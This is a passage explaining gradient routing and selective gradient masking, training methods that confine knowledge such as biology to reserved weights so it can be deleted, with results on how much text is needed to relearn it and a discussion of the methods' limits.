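Another approach is to decide during training where certain knowledge will be stored. Normally, every training example can update every weight. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud and colleagues, 2024) instead masks the gradients to control which parts of the network each example can update. A developer could, for instance, let all the text about a dangerous subject update only a small set of neurons, then delete those neurons after training.

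Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. They reserve some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the knowledge they want to remove, and they treat the training text in three ways:

- Text known to be about the target subject passes through the whole model, but only the reserved weights learn from it.
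- Text known to be about something else passes through the model with the reserved weights set to zero, so the model learns to manage without them.
- Text without a clear label trains all the weights as usual.

After training, the researchers permanently set the reserved weights to zero. They didn't simply filter the training data because a filter always misses some of the target text, and the model then learns from it. With gradient masking, the reserved weights learn much of what the labels missed. To test this, the researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories, reserving one of 32 heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons in each layer for Spanish. Whenever some of the Spanish text was unlabeled, gradient masking removed Spanish more thoroughly than filtering or the earlier form of gradient routing did. It harmed the model's English more than filtering did, but less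 than the earlier form did.

They then trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. At any level of other knowledge, the model knew less biology than models trained on filtered data, but it needed about 6 percent more compute to learn general knowledge.

The removal also held up well under retraining. The researchers measured how much biology text a model needed before it was as good at biology as an ordinary one:

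| How they removed biology | Text needed to relearn it |
| --- | --- |
| RMU, an unlearning method applied after training | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens |

This is much stronger evidence of where the knowledge was stored than a successful edit would be. The researchers chose the weights in advance, and deleting them removed the knowledge. Relearning it took about as much text as if the model had hardly seen the subject.

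It replaces tracing only for developers who train their own models and know in advance what they may want to remove, so it can't be used on a model that already exists. It also works on whole subjects, and deleting biology is simpler than changing the Space Needle's city while leaving other facts about Seattle unchanged. Nobody could reserve separate weights for each of the millions of facts that might need an update. The experiments also used only small models. Less of the target knowledge leaked into the other weights as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, but current models are far larger.

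Models trained this way could also provide a test of tracing, because they learn their facts from ordinary text and a known set of weights holds much of one subject. An experimenter could trace biology facts before deleting anything and see how often the reserved parts score highest. Those parts are spread over every layer, so the trace would have to score individual heads and neurons, which is finer than the layer-by-layer maps that knowledge editing has relied on.
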